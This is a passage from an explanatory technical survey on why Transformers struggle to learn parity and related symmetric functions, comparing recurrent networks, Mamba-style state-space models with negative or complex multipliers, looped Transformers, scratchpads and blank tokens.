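Flipping one bit moves the count of 1s up or down by one, so a symmetric function's average sensitivity depends largely on where its value changes from one count to the next. In strings of five bits, flipping any of the three 0s in a string with two 1s creates a majority, and flipping any of the three 1s in a string with three 1s removes it. There are ten strings of each kind, and no single flip changes the answer for the other twelve, so majority's average sensitivity is 20 × 3 / 32, or about 1.9. For parity,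 all five flips change the answer on all 32 strings, so the average is 5.

| Function | Changes as the count goes from 0 to n | Average sensitivity, 5 bits | Average sensitivity, long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least five 1s | 1 | 0.3 | Shrinks to 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1.9 | About 0.8√n |
| Count divisible by 3 | About 2n/3 | 3.4 | About 0.67n |
| Parity | n | 5 | n |

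The count of 1s at which the output changes also matters. A random string of n bits has about n/2 ones, so a change at five 1s hardly ever affects a long string. Majority changes at the most common counts, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that only the strings next to that change are sensitive to a single flip. At 101 bits, those are the strings with 50 or 51 ones, about 16% of the total, and each has 51 flips that change the answer. At 10,001 bits, they are only 1.6% of the total, with 5,001 such flips each. The average number of such flips per string rises from 8 to 80, while parity's rises from 101 to 10,001.

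For divisibility by m, about one long string in m has a count divisible by m, and all n of its flips change the answer. Reversing each flip also changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is about 2n/m, which grows in proportion to n for any fixed m. Hahn and Rofin's lower limit on sharpness for long strings is the average sensitivity divided by n, which is 2/m for divisibility by m, 1 for parity and 0 for majority. Their theory therefore predicts fragile solutions for every fixed m, though less extreme ones as m grows.

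### Majority tolerates small errors

Attention computes weighted averages, so it can compute majority almost directly. If every position gets equal weight, the attention output is the share of 1s, and the model only has to check whether that share exceeds one half. William Merrill and colleagues described this solution in 2022.

Training doesn't have to find equal weights. If each 1 gets three times the weight of each 0, the 1s receive 6/7 of the weight on 101 and 3/5 on 100. In general, they receive more than 3/4 exactly when they outnumber the 0s. Any other ratio also works at every length, as long as the threshold matches it.

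A slightly wrong threshold causes errors only on nearly balanced strings, whereas a slightly wrong weight in Chiang and Cholak's parity network causes errors on every string whose count falls within a certain range.

The Transformers that Kövér and colleagues trained on 100-bit strings all learned majority perfectly. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer models with eight hidden units on strings of up to 51 bits, using only odd lengths to avoid ties. At ten times the training length, accuracy averaged 82.6% over 20 random seeds.

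A slightly misplaced threshold could produce a score like this. Suppose a model with equal weights answers "majority" when the share of 1s exceeds 0.509 instead of 0.5. It makes no errors on odd lengths up to 51, because the smallest majority share at those lengths is 26 out of 51, or 0.5098. At 511 bits it misclassifies strings with 256 to 260 ones and scores about 83%. At 10,001 bits it scores about 54%, because nearly all random strings have a share of 1s close to one half. So majority also gets harder with length, but gradually.

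Zhu and Chiang also calculated how precise the weights must be. Among all settings of a model's weights within fixed limits, the fraction that computes majority correctly on every string of length n shrinks like 1/(n log n). Their model multiplies attention scores by log n to counter diluted attention, so if a 1 scores δ higher than a 0, it gets n^δ times the weight. For a given threshold, the model is correct on every string only if δ falls within a range about 4/(n log n) wide, which is 0.02 at 51 bits and 0.0013 at 511.

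For parity, the fraction is exactly zero once n exceeds the number of hidden units by more than one. Each hidden unit adds at most one bend to the output as the share of 1s increases, so eight units give at most nine straight pieces. Each piece can cross the decision boundary only once. Parity of n bits needs n crossings, so eight units can produce enough for nine bits but not for ten.

The fraction doesn't always predict training results. When Zhu and Chiang added sine and cosine positional encodings, the fraction for majority shrank much faster, roughly as 1/(n³ log n), but accuracy on long strings was slightly higher, at 87.5%.

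### Counting modulo 3, 5 and more

Besides parity, Bhattamishra and colleagues' 2020 study tested two symmetric languages of bit strings in which the answer depends on remainders. Both come from the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages that researchers often use to test recurrent networks. Tomita 5 contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Tomita 6 contains the strings in which the number of 1s minus the number of 0s is divisible by 3. These are the Bhattamishra and colleagues scores for Transformers with positional encodings, in percent:

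| Language | 2–50 bits | 51–100 bits | Accuracy per position implied by the 2–50 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 6 | 88.8 | 0.0 | About 99.5 |
| Parity | 68.7 | 0.0 | About 98.5 |
| Tomita 5 | 29.3 | 0.0 | About 94 |

The last column assumes evenly spread lengths and independent errors. It's useful because every-step accuracy exaggerates the differences between the languages. This measure also means we can't tell from the zeros on longer strings which language is hardest.

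Tomita 6 is like parity, but with a period of three instead of two. It accepts a bit string when the number of ones minus the number of zeros is a multiple of 3. In a string of n bits with k ones, this difference is 2k − n, so k must leave a particular remainder when divided by 3, and that remainder depends on n. The average sensitivity of Tomita 6 is about two thirds of parity's, which fits its higher score than parity at the trained lengths.

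Tomita 5 is parity with the extra condition that the length must be even. At an odd position, either the count of 0s or the count of 1s must be odd, so the string can never end there. At an even position, the counts are both even or both odd, so the answer is the parity of the 1s. A model must compute parity at every second position and know which positions are even. If all its errors fell on the even positions, it would be right at about 89% of them. The odd positions should make the task easier, but the score is much lower than for parity. Average sensitivity doesn't explain this, since it is n at even lengths, as for parity, and zero at odd ones.

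More recent experiments with other moduli also show failures on longer strings. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) covers moduli from 2 to 100 and maximum training lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30, with test sequences twice as long as the longest training sequences. When models were trained only on the final answer, no score exceeded 0.04, where 0 is the score for guessing, under any of three ways of choosing the training lengths. Sequences of at most five symbols contain little evidence for any rule, so the results for maximum lengths of 20 and 30 matter more.

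*Rational Transductors* (2026) tests a Transformer with two layers and four heads on counting modulo 5. Trained only on sequences of length 40, the model did no better than random guessing on longer ones. The paper attributes this to learned positional encodings, which have no trained values beyond position 40. The missing values are a handicap, but better encodings may not be enough, since Ruoss and colleagues found that randomized position numbers hardly helped on parity.

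Transformers did far better than guessing on the Cycle Navigation task, whose answer is also modulo 5, when tested on strings longer than those in training. This is probably because the number they had to track usually stayed within the range seen in training. A plain count of 1s soon exceeds that range as strings get longer.

### Exact counts

A model normally needs an exact count to find its remainder after division, and large language models often fail to count exactly. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5, a Google model, four tasks: adding a row of 1s, counting the 1s in a row of 1s, counting the 1s in a random string in which 70% of the digits were 1s, and counting how often a word appears in a sentence. Performance fell quickly as the inputs grew longer. When the model had to add a row of around 100 or more 1s, it was quite likely to answer exactly 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest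 that the model estimates quantities instead of counting item by item.

Part of the cause is that attention averages its inputs. Even when a start token or end marker makes it possible to recover the count, each additional 1 changes the result by less than the one before. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects a model that counts the spaces in a text using a single attention layer, with no positional encodings or feed-forward layer.

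If the text consists of n spaces and an end marker, and the marker gets γ times the weight of a space, the spaces receive n/(n + γ) of the total weight. When γ is 1, the shares for one, two, three and four spaces are 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. The steps get smaller, but a linear output needs equal steps because each extra space must raise the answer by exactly 1.

A large γ makes the steps nearly equal but also very small, so the output layer must multiply them by a large number. If it multiplies the share by γ, the estimate is nγ/(n + γ). With γ at 20,000, the estimate for a count of 100 is about 99.502, so rounding gives the right answer for every count up to 100. For counts up to 1,000, γ has to be about 2 million.

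Two weight vectors can share the work of this multiplication, so each has to grow only in proportion to the maximum length L. Shaffy and colleagues proved that layer normalization after attention changes this rate:

| Design | Size the largest weight vector needs | Increase when L grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | L | 10 times |
| Normalization with no learned scaling | L^1.5 | 32 times |
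| Normalization with learned scaling | L^0.75 | 5.6 times |

If the model instead normalizes the symbol vectors before attention, with no learned scaling, the attention scores have an upper limit, and beyond some length no weights give the right count. If attention adds up the contributions without dividing by their total, every space changes the result by the same amount, and fixed weights count correctly at every length.

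The weights grow because the model outputs the count as a single number. A model that treats counting as classification, with a separate output vector for each possible count, can keep its weights bounded. But its storage grows with L, the margins between neighboring counts shrink, and it has no output for a count above L. This is similar to computing parity with a separate test for each count.

These results concern which weights exist, not which ones training finds. Shaffy and colleagues found the same split in training runs with normalization after attention. Weights grew with L in the models that output a number but stayed bounded in the classifiers, whose margins collapsed.

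Softmax attention probably doesn't account for all counting errors in large language models. If it did, different models should get worse at counting in similar ways as lists get longer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that model families gave different wrong numbers for identical prompts. Lists whose words split into more tokens could be easier to count than lists of common words. The paper limits this conclusion to counting list items.

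In exact counting, as in parity, flipping any bit changes the answer, but the count changes only by one. For functions that return a number, Hahn and Rofin define sensitivity by the squared size of the change, so the average of the bits has an average sensitivity of only 1/n. A count that is off by one is nearly right, but it always gives the wrong parity.

### Symmetry or sensitivity?

Sensitivity predicts difficulty much better than symmetry does. The first bit and parity are the clearest pair: "the first bit is 1" depends on order and is easy, while parity ignores order and is hard. Kövér and colleagues trained models on both, along with majority and versions of majority and parity that depend on only 5 to 50 hidden positions. Each training set held 10,000 strings of 100 bits:

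| Function | Symmetric | Average sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 5 hidden bits | No | 1.9 | Similar to majority |
| First bit | No | 1 | Learned perfectly |
| Majority | Yes | 8 | Learned perfectly |
| Parity of 5 hidden bits | No | 5 | Similar to parity |
| Parity of 50 hidden bits | No | 50 | Similar to parity |
| Parity | Yes | 100 | Not learned |

The models had two to six layers and vectors of 16 to 1,024 numbers, so the failure on parity is not limited to narrow models. But training stopped after ten passes without improvement, so runs on parity could have ended before a sudden drop in the loss.

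The Tomita languages also count against symmetry as a predictor of how well Transformers do. Tomita 2 contains the strings 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. Tomita 4 contains the strings without three 0s in a row, and Tomita 7 contains the strings made of a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty. Order matters in all three, yet the Transformers scored at least 92.4% on longer strings, compared with zero on the symmetric Tomita 5 and 6.

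Symmetry affects which design suits a task. In Zhu and Chiang's experiments, models without positional encodings scored 82.6% on majority but 51% on the first bit, which is close to guessing. Models with position numbers scored 100% on the first bit, on inputs ten times the training length.

Average sensitivity doesn't always predict difficulty either. The parity of 5 hidden bits has a lower average sensitivity than majority on 100 bits (5 versus 8), but it is harder to learn because the model has to find which 5 positions matter.

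Zhu and Chiang found another exception in a task called INDEX, in which an extra token gives a position k and the model must return the bit at that position. For any given k, only one bit of the string matters, so the average sensitivity over the string's bits is 1, the same as for returning the first bit. Their models learned INDEX on strings of up to 51 bits but scored only 59.6% at ten times that length.

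The task is hard because one set of weights has to make attention peak at every possible k. A small error in the weights can shift the peak by an amount that grows with k², so it does no harm near the start of a string but makes the answer wrong far along it. When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the shift no longer grew with length, accuracy on the long strings rose to 85.1%.

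## How do recurrent and state-space models do on the same test?

Recurrent networks can learn parity from strings of up to 10 bits and then answer correctly on strings of 10,000. Mamba and other newer recurrent designs, which give up some flexibility for speed, failed the same test until researchers let them multiply their state by −1. Transformers also handle longer strings much better when they can repeat the same layer more times for longer inputs.

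### One bit of state

For parity, the state h of a recurrent network can be a single number, 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". At each symbol the network applies the update rule

new h = a · (old h) + b.

If the symbol is 0, a is 1 and b is 0, so the state stays the same. If the symbol is 1, a is −1 and b is 1, so h becomes 1 − h. Starting from h = 0, the string 1011 gives:

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
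|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The final state is 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

The rule is the same for strings of any length. Changing any one bit changes the final state by 1, whether the string has 10 bits or 10,000, whereas the effect of one bit on a Transformer's averages shrinks as the string gets longer.

Recurrent networks can generalize to strings much longer than those they trained on. Bhattamishra and colleagues' LSTMs scored 100% on strings of 51 to 100 bits, while their Transformers scored zero. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), plain recurrent networks trained only on 16-bit strings scored 100% on 64-bit strings in all five runs. In the most extreme test, from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent layer of 100 units on every string of up to 10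 bits, about 2,000 in all. Its error fell to zero even on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

### Training still has to find the rule

The same kind of network can also fit its training strings perfectly without generalizing. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of training data and the size of the starting weights. With too little data or starting weights that were too large, the network was right on every training string but at chance on strings of 100 bits. With enough data and small starting weights, accuracy at 100 bits jumped straight from 50% to 100%.

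They explain the jump by following the network's state after each string. Early in training, the network gives every string its own state, which amounts to memorizing the answers. Later, some of these states merge. The strings 1 and 111, for instance, have the same parity, so they still have the same parity after any shared continuation. If the network already answers correctly after 1, it can reduce its error by moving the state for 111 closer to the state for 1, because nearby states produce similar outputs. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged in the experiment agreed on every possible continuation.

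Once enough states have merged, every new symbol leads to a state that already exists. The network is then a finite-state machine, so its behavior is determined for inputs of every length. The trained network still had many more states than it needed, but combining the redundant ones gave exactly the two-state parity machine.

LSTMs also learn parity suddenly. In a 2022 study, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained them on 30-bit strings and saw accuracy stay flat for many steps, then rise to nearly 100% within a few. This happened only with the Adam optimizer. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight, neither LSTMs nor Transformers generalized on full or sparse parity.

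LSTMs may learn parity more easily because a larger share of their possible weight settings compute it. The same study drew the weights of 10 million small LSTMs at random, and about one in 30,000 computed the parity of five bits. None of 10 million random Transformers did. A function picked at random from all functions of five bits would have about a one in 4 billion chance of being parity.

This advantage is specific to full parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues also built a data set of 15,000 strings of 30 bits in which the first bit chose the task. If it was 1, the label was the parity of the whole string, and if it was 0, the label was the parity of four particular bits. These are the approximate results for two-layer networks of width 64:

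| Network | Training strings | New strings, full parity | New strings, sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Transformer | 75% | 50% | 100% |

Each network learned the half of the data that the other could not. Solving one half and guessing on the other gives 75% accuracy, which is what the Transformer scored on the training strings.

### Flipping the state means multiplying by −1

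An LSTM passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step, so it must finish each step before starting the next. This is slow on modern hardware, which gets its speed from doing many calculations at once. Linear recurrent networks only multiply the old state h and add to it, as in a · h + b, where a and b depend on the input.

If one step uses a₁ and b₁ and the next uses a₂ and b₂, they combine into a single step with multiplier a₂a₁ and addend a₂b₁ + b₂. Two 1s in a row, for example, give a multiplier of 1 and an addend of 0, because two flips cancel. A computer can combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 symbols.

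The parity rule above is linear, but it needs a multiplier of −1. Mamba, a linear recurrent design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, is a state-space model, a type whose update is derived from equations for systems that change continuously over time. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mamba-3* that this derivation makes the multiplier in Mamba-2, the second version, an exponential between 0 and 1. The multiplier, which controls how quickly the model forgets, can therefore shrink the state but never flip its sign.

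A string of only 1s shows the consequence. Suppose the network adds 1 at each step:

| Multiplier | After one 1 | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The state alternates as parity does only when the multiplier is −1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the state approaches 2, and after about 25 ones it rounds to 2 in standard 32-bit precision. With a multiplier of 1, the state is the count, which needs more digits as it grows and still has to be converted to "odd" or "even".

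Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) turned this into a theorem in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. In real models the state is a vector and the multiplier is a matrix, which scales vectors in certain directions by numbers called eigenvalues. They proved that a linear RNN with a fixed number of layers and finite precision can compute parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn had already proved this for models like Mamba, which multiply each entry of the state separately. The newer proof also covers DeltaNet, whose matrices shrink the state along one direction at a time.

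The repair takes almost no change to the code. Grazzi and colleagues replace Mamba's multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1. In DeltaNet, they replace the multiplier for the chosen direction, 1 − β with β between 0 and 1, with 1 − 2β. Both new multipliers lie between −1 and 1, so the state can't blow up on long inputs.

They trained two-layer models of width 128 on strings of 3 to 40 bits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. Their scores run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and the last column converts them to ordinary accuracy:

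| Model | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 51.1% |
| mLSTM, a linear variant of the LSTM | 0.087 | 54.4% |
| sLSTM, a nonlinear variant | 1.000 | 100% |
| Mamba, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 50.0% |
| Mamba, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 100% |
| DeltaNet, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 50.9% |
| DeltaNet, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 100% |

These are the best of three runs, but the medians are nearly the same, at 1.000 for the changed Mamba and 0.999 for the changed DeltaNet. The models in each pair differ only in the range of the multiplier, so this is much cleaner evidence than most comparisons between architectures provide.

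This experiment is relevant to the dispute about whether Transformers can learn parity, because its Transformer was nearly perfect on strings of the trained lengths. In the 2022 study, Transformers no wider than this one struggled to fit 30,000 strings of 40 bits. Grazzi and colleagues generated 1,024 new strings at each of 100,000 training steps, about 100 million in total, and included short strings as well as long ones. Either difference could explain the better result.

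### Random multipliers, rotations and rounding

Parity can become almost trivial to learn when a network can use negative multipliers. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) considers a linear network with fixed random multipliers. Each of its H state entries has one multiplier for 0s and one for 1s. If the multiplier for 0s is positive and the one for 1s is negative, the sign of that entry gives the parity of the string. The network then only has to learn which sign means "odd", and two examples are enough for that. The paper puts the chance of success at 1 − 2^(−H), or 99.9% for ten entries.

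That figure also counts entries with the opposite signs, which track the parity of the 0s. This parity matches that of the 1s in strings of even length and is the opposite in strings of odd length, so these entries work only if the lengths are all even or all odd. An entry has a one-quarter probability of working at every length, which lowers the chance that at least one of ten entries works to about 94%.

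A slightly inaccurate multiplier also causes problems on long strings. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) gives a minimal model that starts at 1 and multiplies by −1 at each 1, so a negative final state means "odd". If the model learned −0.99 instead, its state after 500 ones would be only about 0.007. The sign would still be right, but the rest of the network would have to detect the sign of a very small number. An LSTM can avoid this because its nonlinear steps can push a drifting state back toward one of two fixed values.

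Some symmetric functions need more than negative multipliers. Multiplying by −1 gives two alternating states, but "count divisible by 3" needs a cycle of three. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo m requires complex eigenvalues unless m is a power of two. A complex multiplier can rotate the state by a third of a turn at each 1, which returns it to the start after three 1s. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several DeltaNet-style reflections per step, since two reflections make a rotation. Lahoti and colleagues build complex multipliers into Mamba-3, a design for general language models.

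*Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) tested which part of that change matters. The scores are again scaled so that guessing gets 0, here with 100 for a perfect result:

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 3.91 | 0.04 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 3.03 | 0.78 |
| Mamba-3 with a fixed rotation | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 95.26 |

A fixed rotation turns the state by the same angle whether the input is 0 or 1, so the state encodes the string's length rather than its number of 1s.

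*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that the theorem about negative eigenvalues assumes exact multiplication, whereas computers round. The paper constructs a version of DeltaNet with no negative eigenvalues that recognizes (aa)*, the strings with an even number of a's, because rounding makes its state cycle. In the paper's experiments, recurrent models without negative eigenvalues also succeeded on the class of tasks that includes parity. The restriction is therefore not absolute for models like DeltaNet, though it was enough to keep DeltaNet at chance in the 2024 experiment.

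Recurrent models have a small, fixed-size state that can hold only so much information. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that this limits linear recurrent networks on other tasks, where they must recall many details of the input. Transformers can look back at every earlier token, which is one reason to build models that combine recurrent and attention layers.

### Transformers that repeat a layer

A standard Transformer has the same number of layers for 10 bits as for 10,000. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, removed this limit by applying one block of layers n times to a string of n bits. For parity, the block was a single layer with vectors of 256 numbers and no positional encodings.

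They also wrote out a program that such a loop could run. At each step, it shifts the whole string one place to the right and combines the bit that arrives at the answer position with the partial answer there, using exclusive-or. On 1011 the bits arrive in reverse order:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit that arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is the same recurrent rule, with the answer position holding the state. The shift and the exclusive-or don't depend on the string's length, so a longer string needs more steps but no new weights.

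Fan and colleagues trained their model on strings of up to 20 bits, gradually moving from short strings to longer ones. They gave it the final answer and the number of steps to run, but not the partial answers. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy was nearly perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. Ordinary Transformers generalized worse, even with 20 layers to match the length of the longest training strings. Models that repeated one block a fixed 20 times also generalized worse, which suggests that sharing weights between layers is not enough unless the number of repetitions grows with the length of the string.

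The step count is a hint because it sets one step per bit, which is half of the algorithm, though it doesn't reveal the parity. In the main results, the model also gets the correct count at test time. Fan and colleagues tried letting the model stop at the step where it was most confident. On parity, this worked when they chose a single stopping point for all test strings of the same length, but less well when each string had its own stopping point.

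The evidence for looping is also narrower than for recurrence, because looped models were tested on strings only about twice the training length, while Van Rossem and Saxe tested recurrent networks at up to a thousand times the training length. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) finds that looped Transformers reuse the same internal steps past their training length, but its task is following links in a knowledge graph, with training inputs up to length 12 and tests at 15 and 20.

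The successful models can all perform more flips as the string grows, either because they carry a state from symbol to symbol or because they add layers. Doubling the string's length doubles the computation in a recurrent network. In a looped Transformer, it doubles the number of steps and quadruples the attention scores in each step, so the computation grows eightfold.

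## What changes when the model can write intermediate steps?

A Transformer that writes down the running parity can learn parity at lengths where similar models that answer directly fail. In one experiment, a model with one layer and one attention head learned the parity of all the bits in 100-bit strings this way. The written steps serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's state, but the model stores them in its own text. Finding the right bit at each step is still hard, and one large language model made most of its mistakes there on long inputs.

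### One bit at a time

Researchers call the intermediate results that a model writes before its answer a scratchpad, or chain of thought. For 1011, the scratchpad is the running parity:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each result is the exclusive-or of the previous result and the next bit. At step 4 the model can ignore the first three bits, because the 0 it wrote at step 3 is their parity.

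Hahn and Rofin's Theorem 7 shows that writing intermediate steps can lower the sensitivity of the function the model has to compute. For parity, the input at each step is the string and everything written so far, but only flipping the next bit or the last result changes the output. The sensitivity is therefore 2 for a string of any length, compared with n for computing the parity of n bits directly. The theorem covers every finite-state machine, because the next state always depends only on the current state and the next symbol.

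Their lower limit on sharpness, which is the average sensitivity divided by the length, therefore shrinks to zero for each step. To test this, they trained a Transformer in which one stack of layers reads the string and another writes the running parity. Its sharpness hardly rose with length and was still low at around 300 bits, whereas their models that answered directly had nearly reached a sharpness of 1 by about 30 bits.

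A scratchpad helps with parity by replacing one function that is hard to learn with many easy ones. Scratchpads also let Transformers solve problems that a fixed number of layers probably can't, but that can't be why they help with parity, since two layers are enough to compute it in principle.

But a scratchpad doesn't guarantee length generalization. At step 500 the model has to find bit 500, which resembles the INDEX task on which Zhu and Chiang's models did poorly at ten times the training length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* tested Transformers trained to write out their steps while counting modulo 15 and modulo 20. On sequences twice as long as the longest in training, they scored at most 0.01, where 0 is the score for guessing.

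### How much the model has to write

The full scratchpad for parity has one symbol per bit, and the network has to run once for each symbol. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that under unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position, the number of steps for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string.

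The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some bits in advance. Once a suitable share of the bits is fixed, every vector in the network depends on only a few of the remaining ones, and fixing a limited number of those determines one written symbol. Suppose 90,000 bits of a 100,000-bit string are still free, and determining each symbol requires fixing 20 of them. Fixing 20,000 bits then determines a whole scratchpad of 1,000 symbols, including the answer, and leaves 70,000 free. Flipping any one of those 70,000 bits changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model cannot be correct on every input.

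A Transformer with unique hard attention can recognize some regular languages, such as the strings that contain no 0, without a scratchpad. For every other regular language, it needs a scratchpad that grows in proportion to the input.

The theorem doesn't cover soft attention, which can compute parity without any scratchpad. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of Transformer could learn to use a much shorter scratchpad. They trained Transformers on strings of 1 to 500 bits with only every k-th step written out. For k = 2, the scratchpad for 1011 is 1, 1 instead of 1, 1, 0, 1. The models succeeded up to about k = 3. At k = 3, each step has to combine three new bits with the last result, so its sensitivity is 4. The scratchpad is a third as long but still grows with the length of the string.

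### Learning from the steps

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted how many training strings a Transformer needs to learn k-sparse parity with and without a scratchpad. The scratchpad was the running parity of the k relevant bits. They used GPT-2-style models with one to four layers and heads, drew new strings at every step, and stopped training when a model first answered every validation string correctly.

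On 30-bit strings with one to four relevant bits, models without a scratchpad needed exponentially more training strings as the number of relevant bits grew, while models with a scratchpad needed only roughly linearly more. Another experiment used 100-bit strings and a model with one layer and one head. Without a scratchpad, this model used up all ten million strings it was allowed whenever four or more bits were relevant. With a scratchpad, it learned every case tested, from 20 relevant bits to all 100, which is full parity.

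Intermediate steps make parity easier to learn because each step depends on only one new bit. Among training strings where the last written result is 1, the next result is always the opposite of the next relevant bit and is uncorrelated with every other bit. Gradient training can pick up this signal almost immediately. Without the steps, no single bit correlates with the answer when k, the number of relevant bits, is above 1. Wen and colleagues prove that attention in a simplified one-layer model settles on the right bit at each step after a fixed number of updates. In a model trained on 40-bit strings with 20 relevant bits, the i-th written symbol attended mostly to the i-th relevant bit.

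Repeating the same strings also helps a model without a scratchpad, though much less. With six relevant bits out of 20, models of almost every size reached perfect accuracy within 1,000 passes over 10,000 strings. With a scratchpad, five passes were enough. More strings again made training harder for a four-layer model without a scratchpad, which learned the task from 50,000 strings but failed with a million.

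Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove a stronger result for a different scratchpad. Their model combines the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one remains. For eight relevant bits, it writes four results, then two, then one. Bits are +1 or −1, so the parity of two bits is their product. If attention gives each of the two bits half the weight, it outputs their average, which is 1, 0 or −1. The feed-forward layer then computes the product by mapping 0 to −1 and both 1 and −1 to 1.

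Before training, attention is uniform. The gradient for a step then contains averages of the target result multiplied by two earlier symbols. If those two are the right pair, the product is 1 on every string. For almost any other pair, it averages to nearly zero. A single update with a large learning rate can therefore move the attention to the right pair at every step. The proof requires slightly more than d² training strings of length d.

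Kim and Suzuki also ran experiments on 64-bit strings, 32 of whose bits were relevant. All four versions trained on 100,000 strings:

| What the model trained on | Result |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | Stuck at the error of always outputting 0 |
| Labels for every step, building on the model's own earlier steps | Improved on the steps, but never on the final answer |
| Labels for every step, building on the correct earlier steps | Solved |
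| Labels for every step, with later steps blocked until the earlier ones work | Solved, one level at a time |

In the second row, errors accumulate because the last step combines two results that are useful only if every step below them is correct. In the third row, the model trains on each step as if it had already solved the earlier ones correctly, a method called teacher forcing.

All of these labels greatly narrow the search for the relevant bits. There are about 1.8 quintillion ways to choose 32 bits out of 64, but at most 4,371 pairs to choose from in a single step. Whoever writes the labels must already know which bits are relevant, so most of the search is done before training. The same paper proves that gradient training on the final answer alone, with limited precision, can need far more updates. In full parity every bit is relevant, so the labels help only by splitting up the computation.

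A Transformer can even compute parity with steps after training on a different task. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, studied "even pairs", the task of deciding whether the pairs 01 and 10 occur an even number of times in total. This sounds harder than parity, but the total is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, so the model only has to compare two symbols. To get parity, they run the trained model repeatedly. After each run, they append 0 if it answered "same" and 1 if it answered "different", then delete the first symbol. For 1011:

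| Run | String | First and last symbol | Appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | Same | 0 |
| 2 | 0110 | Same | 0 |
| 3 | 1100 | Different | 1 |

The last appended symbol is the parity, 1. In each run, the last symbol holds the result so far and the first symbol is the next bit. Deleting the first symbol keeps the next bit at the front, so the model doesn't have to search for it. It also keeps the string at a length the model has already handled.

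Huang, Liang and Yang also trained a one-layer model directly on the steps for parity. The gradients vanished until they added the even-pairs task on shorter strings to the training. They prove that training then succeeds, but they tested parity only on four-bit strings, so the evidence for longer strings is theoretical.

### Blank tokens

Researchers can test whether extra positions alone help by adding blank tokens, meaningless symbols such as "...", after the string. The model can compute at these positions, but it writes no intermediate results there for later steps to use. The extra computation therefore runs in parallel, whereas each step of a scratchpad can use the one before.

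In theory, what Transformers can compute with blank tokens depends on their numerical precision. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* shows that with polynomially many blank tokens and fixed precision, they can compute exactly the functions in AC⁰, which excludes parity. If the precision can grow with the logarithm of the string's length, they can compute exactly the functions in TC⁰, which includes parity and also allows gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1s. Amiri and colleagues prove that under unique hard attention, no polynomial number of blank tokens is enough for parity, although an exponential number would be.

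In the pause-token experiments, the model with a causal mask fell to chance on longer strings even when it was also trained to predict the running parity. The mask is part of the problem, because only the last position can attend to the whole string. Blank tokens placed after the string can each attend to all of it. With one blank token per bit, the experimenters could train the j-th to predict whether the string has at least j ones, using the same labels they gave the model without a mask.

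With these labels, the masked model with blank tokens did better than the masked model without them, and even better than the model without a mask. The two masked models were trained on different labels, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blank tokens. Without any extra labels, blank tokens didn't help. Amiri and colleagues found that models did much worse with blank tokens than with written steps, even when there were far more blank tokens than bits. Blank tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but it has to be trained on what to compute there.

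### Large language models

In early informal trials, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Given several examples and a new string, it assigned 0 and 1 roughly equal probability and tended to copy the previous line. In later tests, written steps helped language models too, though less reliably than they helped small models trained only on the task.

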